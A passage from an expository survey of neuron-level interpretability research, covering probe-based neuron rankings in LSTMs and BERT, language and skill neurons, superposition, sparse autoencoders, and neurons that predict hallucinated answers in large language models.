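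The results confirmed this. When the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time, usually matching it to the outer subject. It did much better on the outer verb. It also did better on the inner verb when no noun came between that verb and its subject, as in "The boy that the girls love knows the farmer", where the short-range neurons can help.

This experiment is a valuable addition to the ablations because it leaves the network intact, so the failure can't be a side effect of unnatural activations. The researchers had also predicted the failure from what they knew about the number neurons. A network with many spare neurons for tracking grammatical number over long distances should not have failed in this way.

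They also gave such sentences to 61 Italian students, who had to spot wrong verbs. The students missed more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, as the networks' results had suggested, but did slightly better than chance even on the hardest sentences.

The follow-up suggests that LSTMs store grammatical number in single neurons because each cell has its own gates, and that other types of network may develop a different mechanism. The explanation based on gates also fits the sentiment neuron.

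### Ranking neurons with a probe

Deleting neurons one at a time works less well in larger networks with more redundancy, so a second line of research uses probes. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained LSTMs to translate or to predict the next word, then searched them for neurons whose activations indicate a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They used an elastic-net probe, which chooses between similar neurons less arbitrarily than a pure L1 probe.

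The probe has a separate set of weights for each part of speech. To combine them into one ranking, the method first selects the neurons with the largest weights for each part of speech, stopping when they account for a small percentage of the total weight. It then raises this percentage step by step. Neurons selected earlier rank higher.

Some of the top neurons are easy to interpret. In a network that translates English into French, the ten words that most activated one neuron were nine month names and "presidential". Another responded to "no", "not", "nothing" and similar words. For small, closed groups of words, such as months, a few neurons accounted for a quarter of the probe's total weight, whereas it took several dozen to reach that share for nouns and verbs.

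The accuracies should be compared with a strong baseline, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. On English, giving every word its most common tag scored 91.6%. A probe on all of the translation network's roughly 2,000 neurons scored 93.5%, but a new probe on only the top 20% scored 91.2%, slightly below the baseline.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to the transformer BERT, in which they counted 9,984 neurons (768 in each of 13 layers). They added neurons from the top of the ranking until a new probe using only those neurons scored within half a percentage point of one using all of them. For parts of speech, 400 neurons (4%) were enough. The probe using these 400 scored 95.86% on the final test data, compared with 96.04% for the probe using all the neurons, and 96.48% on the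 development data, compared with 96.10%. A more complex task, labelling each word's grammatical role with one of 1,272 tags, required 1,500 neurons.

They also checked whether the probes were memorising words. They gave each word a random but fixed tag, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word. The probe on all 9,984 neurons scored about 82% on these tags and the probe on the 400 scored about 64%, so using fewer neurons reduced memorisation but didn't eliminate it.

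### The lowest-ranked neurons do almost as well

The 400 neurons, 4% of BERT's total, may not be the only ones that store parts of speech. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, tested this by giving a new probe the same number of random or bottom-ranked neurons. The table compares the results with those of an earlier test, which kept the original probe and set all but 20% of its inputs to zero.

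| Neurons kept | Original probe, 20% kept | New probe, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 90.16% | 95.92% |
| Random | 28.45% | 94.12% |
| Lowest-ranked | 16.86% | 93.20% |
| All neurons | 96.16% | 96.16% |

Testing with the original probe mostly confirms that the probe relied on the neurons it had given large weights, so the top neurons seem to contain nearly all the information. A new probe does well even with the lowest-ranked neurons, because it can learn to use whatever neurons it has. The information is clearly not confined to the top neurons, although random ones lead to 44% more errors. In a multilingual version of BERT, the ranking made practically no difference for English, with accuracies of 94.60% for the top neurons, 94.55% for random ones and 94.48% for the lowest-ranked.

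This also affects the counts of neurons for each part of speech. Each count is the number of neurons the probe relied on, but many other sets of the same size might have done nearly as well.

Further training can also change redundancy. After another transformer, XLNet, was trained further on question answering, its lowest-ranked neurons scored 10.39% on parts of speech, down from 91.20%. The same training made almost no difference in BERT. A finding about localisation in a general-purpose model may therefore not apply after the model is trained further.

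### Neurons that separately trained networks share

Another way to find important neurons requires no labels. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if a neuron matters for translation, separately trained networks should develop similar ones. They trained 18 LSTM networks with 500 neurons in the layer they studied. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three merely reproduced the English sentence. They scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network:

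$$\text{score}(x_i^m)=\max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\big|\rho(x_i^m,x_j^{m'})\big|$$

Here *x*ᵢᵐ is the activation of neuron *i* in network *m* over the words of the test sentences, and ρ is the correlation.

In a network translating into Spanish, setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only two or three. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, which accounted for 92% of one neuron's variation.

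Most of the networks had one neuron that was much better than any other at detecting words inside brackets or quotation marks. In one English–Russian network, the best neuron had an F1 score of 0.81 and the second-best only 0.15. But one of the French networks had no dedicated neuron, and its two best scored 0.35 and 0.33.

One neuron in an English–Arabic network responded positively to present-tense verbs and negatively to past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its F1 score for tense was about 0.66, and it also responded weakly to some nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". In seven of the 14 other translation networks, the neuron most correlated with this one was also that network's best predictor of tense.

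Bau and colleagues suggest that the networks that only copy English don't develop tense neurons, because copying doesn't require them. The evidence from the three copying networks is mixed. In two of them, the most correlated neuron was useless for predicting tense, but those networks may have had a tense neuron that behaved differently. In the third, the most correlated neuron was the network's best predictor of tense, with an F1 of 0.51.

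They then changed the activations of such neurons during translation and could alter the tense, number and gender of the output, with varying success.

Dalvi and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking by deleting neurons from a translation network. Deleting the neurons ranked highest for part of speech damaged translations less than deleting the neurons most shared across separate networks, but more than deleting the least-shared ones. This suggests that the neurons a probe ranks highest contribute to translation but aren't the most important ones. They measured damage with BLEU, which scores overall translation quality, so counting errors that involve parts of speech would be a fairer test of part-of-speech neurons.

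### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticized the usual practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking by how well the same probe performs with the top neurons. A high score could mean that the ranking is good, or that the probe is good enough to succeed with almost any neurons.

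To separate the two, they paired probes with rankings from other methods. They compared three ways to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT:

- Dalvi and colleagues' method, which uses the weights of a linear probe.
- A method based on a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. It adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the probe most.
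- A new method without a probe, called Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for the possible values of an attribute, such as masculine and feminine.

They tested each ranking in its normal order and in reverse, along with a random ranking, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In nearly half of the combinations, every normal ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse. In the others, one of the two probes did better with random or reverse-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. Anyone judging rankings by the usual method would have preferred a random ranking to a sensible one.

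The Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the linear probe, partly because it was better at memorising words. But it failed badly on some attributes because the activations didn't follow a normal distribution. The linear probe did better with the neurons ranked highest by the Gaussian method when it used only a few neurons, but better with its own ranking when it used many.

Comparing all the rankings, including a random one, with a single probe avoids the confusion.

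### Setting neurons to zero or shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism is that a probe measures what information the neurons contain, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they changed the top neurons in one layer, ran the rest of the model, and checked which word it predicted. They were looking for errors in which the model predicts the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes" after they changed the tense neurons. "Prepared" would not count, because it is a form of a different verb.

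Deleting neurons by setting them to zero worked poorly. In most cases, deleting 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons did not affect the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or, after more deletions, meaningless punctuation. For some attributes, deleting neurons from the bottom of the ranking produced more of the desired errors than deleting them from the top.

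They had more success with shifting the activations towards another value of the attribute:

$$h'_j=h_j+\alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big)$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and *q*ⱼ(*z*) and *q*ⱼ(*z*′) are its average activations for the current value and the desired one, such as masculine and feminine. The factor αⱼ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and declines to 0 for the last.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest caused errors in 1% of predictions, but never the intended error, which was the right word with the wrong gender. Shifting the same neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions and produced the intended error in 37% of all predictions. Shifting the bottom-ranked neurons had no effect.

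One reason for the contrast is that zero isn't a neutral value or the opposite of the current one. Suppose a neuron averages 0.3 for masculine words and −0.1 for feminine ones. Setting it to zero changes a typical masculine word's activation by only 0.3, and many other neurons still indicate that the word is masculine. Shifting it with a factor of 8 changes the activation by −3.2, to −2.9, far below the feminine average. A shift that large can outweigh the neurons that still indicate the correct gender, whereas setting one neuron to zero only removes its contribution.

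The shift in this example is much larger than the deletion and produces activations that ordinary text might never cause, so, like clamping, it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the neurons. The model could also see the word it was predicting, so it only had to reproduce that word, and redundant information could easily make up for deleted neurons.

Probeless was usually the most effective ranking for choosing which neurons to shift. In the last layer, shifting 80 neurons chosen by Probeless changed the grammatical number of Spanish words in 40% of predictions, compared with 23% for 150 neurons chosen by the linear ranking and 16% for 140 chosen by the Gaussian ranking. For English tense, the linear ranking was slightly more successful but needed about twice as many neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses.

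This conclusion is plausible, but the test favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between two averages, and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the same difference. The neurons Probeless selects therefore change the most, which might explain why they have a greater effect and also cause more unwanted errors. A fairer comparison would shift each set of neurons by the same total amount.

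Durrani and colleagues' later paper supports the point that good neurons for prediction and good neurons for intervention can differ. They used Probeless to select BERT neurons for chunking, a task that divides sentences into short phrases. A new probe scored 90.36% with the Probeless neurons, 92.57% with the same number of random neurons and 94.99% with neurons from the linear ranking. Probeless scores each neuron separately, so it may select many that carry the same information, which is a disadvantage for a probe but not for an intervention that pushes them all in one direction.

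A researcher can use a probe to find candidate neurons but should use interventions to decide whether the network relies on them. If setting a neuron to zero has no effect, it is worth deleting similar neurons along with it, or shifting its value within its normal range, before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

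## Language, topic and task neurons in large language models

In a transformer, the feedforward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights outside the word embeddings. Each one turns the list of numbers *h* for a token into a longer list of activations *a*, then turns these back into a list of the original length:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b),\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{out}}a$$

In this section, the neurons are the values in *a*. The function σ acts on each value separately, much as ReLU does, so these neurons are more likely to develop individual meanings than the numbers examined in the BERT studies in the previous section. Those were the numbers a layer passes on to the next, and little in training pushes them to have individual meanings.

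### Choosing *k* neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched the neurons of seven language models for more than 100 properties of text, including the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupation of a named person. The models belong to the Pythia family, from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest has 524,288.

Their probes could use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, one can try every neuron, but even one layer of the smallest model has about 7.6 × 10²¹ possible sets of eight, so they compared several faster ways to choose neurons. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, as Probeless does, and takes the top *k*. Another takes the *k* neurons with the largest weights in an L1 probe. The most thorough, optimal sparse probing, can prove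 that no other set would do better, but it often hit the one-minute time limit before finishing. After choosing the neurons, they fitted a new probe to them and scored it on held-out data. The table gives the F1 scores for the best layer, averaged over models and properties.

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 8 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference between averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
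| L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

The simplest method does about as well as the slowest. Choosing a single neuron at random does much worse, but eight randomly chosen neurons already carry a lot of information.

If a probe detects a property poorly from one neuron but well from several, the property may be spread over neurons that each respond to many things, or it may combine simpler properties that have their own neurons. For example, a model could recognise living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for women and one for football. A probe would then need all three neurons, although each has a clear meaning.

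### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues searched for language neurons using about 28,000 passages in nine languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and looked for the neuron that best predicted the language. Because an average can't distinguish a neuron that fires throughout French text from one that fires only on French nouns, they also recorded the activation on every token and plotted separate histograms for French and non-French text. The French neuron in the smallest model was active almost exclusively on French tokens.

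Such a neuron can help a language model predict the next word. For example, "die" is a verb in English and an article in German, so the word likely to follow it depends on the language. A similar neuron in a larger model responds to the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go.

Setting the French neuron to zero raised the model's error in predicting French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. This is a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons. In the model with 524,288 neurons, deleting a neuron that appears to respond to US patent documents raised the error by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the model, but the two neurons also appear to represent different properties.

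The paper is cautious about claiming that the neuron responds only to French. The neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages, which is a reasonable extension of the concept. A response to something very rare would be harder to notice, because a random sample of text would contain few examples of it.

### Detecting a language before using it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the same small model. The neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97 on held-out tokens split evenly between the two languages. When they fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text, the model's error on German text rose by more than 10%.

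The neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and enables later parts of the network to complete some German phrases. For 189 three-token sequences, holding the neuron's activation constant more than doubled the error. Quirke and colleagues chose these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so the effect on typical German text is much smaller.

EleutherAI published copies of the model from many points in training, so the group could see when the neuron began to matter. The neuron predicted the language well long before the network relied on it much. Its F1 score was already 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but holding its activation fixed at checkpoint 20 raised the error on German by only 0.4%, and the effect didn't pass 10% until around checkpoint 100.

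At some point in training, 229 neurons, almost 2% of the total, reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Someone who searched only for good predictors at checkpoint 10 would have found many German neurons that the network barely used.

### Superposition

A language model needs to recognise far more things than it has neurons. One solution is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting each neuron take part in several of them. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French.) Suppose that four neurons have to detect six word pairs, and that each pair activates two neurons:

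| Word pair | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| credit card | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| living room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| high school | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron fires on three pairs, so none identifies a pair on its own. But a later layer can compute *A* + *B* − 1 and turn negative results into zero. The result is 1 for "social security" and 0 for the other five pairs. The same method works for every pair, and 2,048 neurons would give about 2.1 million combinations of two.

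The scheme fails when two features are present at once. If "prime factors" and "living room" could occur at the same token, all four neurons would be 1 and the later layer would detect all six pairs. This can't happen with word pairs, because only one can end at a given token. But a text can be in French and also be about law, contain a quotation and end a sentence. Neel Nanda, who supervised Gurnee and colleagues, later wrote that it had helped him understand superposition more clearly to contrast compound words, which are easy to superpose, with a language, which merits its own neuron.

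In a Pythia model with a billion weights, Gurnee and colleagues found a real case much like the example. Three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other text the researchers examined.

They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In the example, the later layer needs to subtract 1 to suppress partial matches. In a more general construction, packing more features into the same space requires larger weights and larger subtractions. The first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models showed this pattern much more strongly than the rest. This is indirect evidence of superposition, because something else could produce the same pattern.

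### Why narrow test data flatter a neuron

Superposition can make a neuron look much more specific than it is. Suppose someone tests neuron *A* as a detector of "social security", using "social media" and "national security" as negative examples. The neuron scores 100%, and would score the same on held-out data of the same kind. But in ordinary text it also fires on "prime factors" and "credit card". If the three phrases are equally common, two-thirds of its activations are false positives.

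Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words. For each, they used 2,000 passages that ended in the compound and 8,000 that ended in a two-word phrase containing only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to "prime factors", but in 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most, it responded to part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe".

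Rare properties cause a similar problem even with varied negative examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on the test set, but in full documents less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the others were on section headings. The neuron had a sensible meaning, but the label "title neuron" was too narrow.

### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, searched for neurons that predict the labels for a whole task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used RoBERTa-base, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Before the search, they adapted the model to each task by prompt tuning, which places a few vectors in front of the text and trains them while the model's weights stay fixed. They then read each neuron's activation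 only at these added positions.

The scoring has four steps:

1. For each neuron and prompt position, compute the average activation over the training examples.
2. Answer "yes" when the activation exceeds this average, and measure the accuracy Acc on separate development examples.
3. Take the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc, since a neuron that is reliably wrong is just as informative as one that is reliably right.
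4. Keep the best position, and average the result over five prompts trained from different random starts.

For example, if a neuron's accuracies at three positions are 0.55, 0.12 and 0.70, the 0.12 becomes 0.88, and the neuron's score for that prompt is 0.88, the highest of the three. This method always uses the average as the threshold instead of tuning it. Wang and colleagues call the neurons with the highest scores skill neurons. For tasks with three labels, they split the task into yes-or-no questions and combined the best neuron for each.

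| Task | Full model | Best neurons, learned prompt | Best neurons, random prompt | Same search, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| Sentiment, tweets (3 labels) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Inference, MNLI (3 labels) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Inference, QNLI | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
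| Topic, AG News | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| Topic, DBpedia | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% |

With a learned prompt, one or two neurons do about as well as the full model on every task except tweets. The scores were measured on the same development examples used to select the neurons and positions, so they are slightly inflated. But the search in networks with random weights had the same advantage and still scored close to chance on several tasks, which suggests the inflation is small.

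The prompt was trained on the labels, so a skill neuron may simply pass on an answer that the prompted model has already worked out. Wang and colleagues argue that the neurons acquired their skills during the original training, because even random prompts reveal some of them. The last two columns support this strongly for news topics and fairly well for sentiment in reviews. With a random prompt, accuracy on MNLI is only a few points above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and accuracy on tweets is no better than with random weights. On these two tasks, the neurons become good predictors only after the prompt has been trained on the task.

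To test whether the model uses these neurons, the group added random noise to the neurons' activations. Accuracy fell much more than when they disturbed randomly chosen neurons. Noise in neurons selected on film reviews also hurt the classification of tweets, so the neurons seem to handle sentiment in general rather than in one dataset. The result also held for models adapted to the tasks by two other methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged.

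In a further test, they kept only the top 2% of neurons active in nine of the 12 layers and fixed the others at their average activations. After prompt tuning, the reduced model still scored 89.3% on SST-2 and 70.0% on MNLI. A small set of neurons can therefore be enough for a task, but we would need to repeat the test with a random 2% to know how much the choice of neurons matters.

### Task-specific neurons

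Later work moved from RoBERTa to chat models, which can do many tasks without further training. Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, defined task-specific neurons as those that matter a lot for one task and little for others. They studied eight tasks in Llama-2-7b-chat. They computed how sensitive the model's error is to each neuron's weights at the special markers that separate instructions, examples and answers. For each task, they selected the 5% of neurons to which the error was most sensitive, or 17,613 neurons.

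Multiplying these neurons' activations by 0 or 0.05 cut average accuracy on the target task from 56.8% to 13.8%, and accuracy on the other seven tasks fell to 26.8%. Suppressing random neurons had little effect, leaving accuracy at 55.3% on the target task and 54.2% on the others. The neurons clearly matter for the target task, but they don't meet the second half of the definition because suppressing them also impairs other tasks.

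Suppressing the neurons for sentiment left the model with 5% of its original accuracy on sentiment and 12% on recognising emotions, an overlap that makes sense because the tasks are similar. Other results are harder to reconcile with the neurons' task labels. Suppressing the neurons for matching medical questions left 58% of the accuracy on that task but only 36% on sentiment. Suppressing the neurons for cause and effect harmed performance on four other tasks more than on cause and effect itself.

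The results on classifying tweets as positive or negative give another reason to doubt that the model lost task-specific knowledge. A model that could no longer judge sentiment but still gave a label would score around 50%, but accuracy fell to 3.3%. In the examples that Song and colleagues print, the model wrote fluent, irrelevant text instead of answering, such as the opening of an article about pop stars. The suppressed neurons may have helped the model recognise that it should give a label. This would fit the way they were selected, at the markers that organise the conversation, and would explain why performance fell on so many tasks at once.

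With the neurons amplified, average accuracy on the target task was 54.0%, slightly below the unmodified model's, and the largest gain on any task was only 5.1 points.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (January 2026), Li, Pang and colleagues looked for neurons that support a task and neurons that hinder it. The "bad" neurons push the model towards wrong answers. They differ from the reversed neurons in the study of skill neurons, because a neuron with low activations for positive reviews can still be very useful to a model.

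They turned each task into multiple-choice questions with four options. To score a neuron, they estimated how its activation affects the probability of the right option relative to the other three. Earlier methods used the probability of the right answer among all possible tokens, which can mislead. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A neuron that doubles all four seems helpful by the earlier measure because it raises the right option to 0.4. But the right option's share of the four options' total probability stays at 50%, so the neuron has only made the model more likely to answer with one of the options.

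A model can also get a question right because it favours option A. Li and colleagues therefore asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and added up each neuron's scores. They discarded neurons that helped on one question and hurt on another, then selected the remaining ones with the highest and lowest totals.

To improve performance, the researchers doubled the good neurons' activations and set the bad ones to zero, and to damage it they did the reverse. In two Llama 2 models and one from the Baichuan 2 family, this controlled performance better than earlier methods did on four tasks, ranging from finding names in a sentence to common-sense reasoning. But they selected the neurons using only five questions per task, which is very few for a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons. They used 100 questions to test whether the selected set works,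 but selecting with another five questions might well have produced a different set.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest study so far, covering 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks fall into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

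Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". For every neuron, Han and colleagues estimated what would happen if its activation on the first input were replaced by its activation on the second:

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{second}}-a_{\text{first}})\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here *m* is the model's preference for the first answer over the second. If the activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is −0.6. This approximation, called attribution patching, scores all neurons at once, so the group didn't have to change each one separately. The group kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

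The sets of important neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 229 in the first case and 58 in the second. Random sets of this size would share about one, so even tasks in different domains have many important neurons in common.

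Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks:

| Neurons replaced | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is far more specific than what Song and colleagues found, and it involves a fiftieth of the share of neurons. Much of the improvement probably comes from using pairs of inputs. Both inputs in a pair require the model to understand the instructions and produce an answer, so neurons that do only this activate similarly on both and receive low scores.

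Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results, so the drops aren't caused only by activations from the second input pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects instead of carrying out the reasoning. Han and colleagues argue against this. They found that the overlap between neurons remained informative after they accounted for similarity in meaning between the prompts. They also found that GPT-2, a much weaker model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the split between language and everything else. The GPT-2 comparison is less convincing, since a weak model may also represent the topics less distinctly.

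The study is good evidence that small groups of neurons matter mainly for one broad kind of task. It provides little evidence about single neurons, because 0.1% of the neurons in a model of this size is still many neurons. The social neurons had only a modest effect on other social tasks, so the model must have other ways to do them.

### Are neurons the right units?

If each neuron helps represent several features, it may be better to look for the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a much longer list of values, most of which must be zero for any given input. In the earlier example, an ideal SAE would replace the four neurons with six features, one for each word pair. Its features are directions, like the one for sentiment, but the SAE finds them without labels.

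Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their features miss part of what the model computes. They may also split one concept into several features, and they have to be trained for each model.

Many researchers accepted these costs because they believed that a behaviour involves too many neurons to study individually. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for a behaviour. They tested each circuit by fixing all the other neurons at their averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also fixed only the circuit's neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

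About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly on held-out sentences. Neurons are counted separately for each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because they used the output of each feedforward layer instead of the activations inside it, which made the circuits about 100 times larger, and because they used a less accurate estimate of each neuron's importance.

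This is compatible with superposition, because the test measures how few neurons are enough for agreement in four simple types of sentence, and those neurons may do other things in other texts. For example, neuron *A* would belong to a small circuit for "social security" even though it also fires on "credit card".

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than the circuits of other tasks do. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons whose estimated importance was in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples of the task.

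They measure a circuit's specificity as the drop in accuracy on its own task when it is deleted, minus the average drop when other tasks' circuits are deleted. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which they also tested SAE features, the average gap was 29.7% of the original accuracy for neurons and 28.3% for features. Features were therefore no more specific than neurons, but both were much more specific than whole layers and attention heads, whose circuits showed no gap.

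Neurons and SAE features both did poorly on consistency. On average, only about 4% of the neurons that were important for one example belonged to the task's circuit. In a model with 229,376 neurons, that is about 900 of the 22,900 neurons important for each example. So most of the neurons that matter for adding two particular numbers don't matter for addition in general. SAE features were only slightly more consistent.

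The method also affects which neurons researchers identify. Two ways of estimating importance produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 16%, which for circuits of equal size would mean sharing about 28% of their neurons. A list of "the addition neurons" therefore depends partly on the method used to find them, even if deleting those neurons damages addition.

SAEs also often predict labels less well than methods trained on labelled examples, according to two 2025 studies that Arora and colleagues cite, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because an SAE learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations, whether or not they match the target task. Someone who already has labels can train a probe on them directly, so SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody has thought to label.

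## Hallucination detectors in large language models

When a language model doesn't know the answer to a question, it often makes one up. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. The target task in this section is to tell from a few neurons whether a model's answer is false.

An internal estimate of whether it knows the answer should help a language model predict text, even though nobody trains it to report whether its answers are false. A model that knows a country's capital can give almost all the probability to one name, while one that doesn't should spread it over several.

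In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a set of neurons they named H-Neurons, usually fewer than one in 1,000, predicts whether an answer is false. Like skill neurons, H-Neurons are values inside the feedforward layers, but finding them does not require a trained prompt.

### Selecting H-Neurons

The method has six steps:

1. Ask the model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and sample ten answers to each.
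2. Keep 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without admitting ignorance.
3. Have GPT-4o mark the words that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".
4. Measure every neuron's contribution at each token, and average it separately over the marked words and the rest of the response.
5. Train an L1 probe to distinguish the marked words of false answers from everything else, which includes the marked words of true answers and the unmarked words of both.
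6. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The measure of contribution in step 4 is called CETT:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{|a_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

Here *a*ⱼ,ₜ is the activation of neuron *j* at token *t*, *w*ⱼ is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the layer's output, and *h*ₜ is that output. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and weights of 0.3 and 0.4, its contribution has length 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 1/20 = 0.05. A neuron with a high activation but tiny output weights has a low CETT, because it hardly affects later layers.

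### Accuracy in six models

Gao and colleagues trained the probe only on TriviaQA, then tested it on new answers to TriviaQA questions, on web searches phrased as questions (NQ-Open), on biomedical questions (BioASQ), and on questions about things that don't exist. True and false answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy of the H-Neurons, then that of the random neurons.

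| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
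| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons outperformed the random neurons by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 on biomedical questions, although the probe had no biomedical training examples. Only about nine of Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons are H-Neurons.

The invented questions, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?", have no correct answer, so the truthful responses must be those in which the model declined to give one. The classifier therefore only had to tell refusals from answers, which should be easier than telling true answers from false ones. This may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

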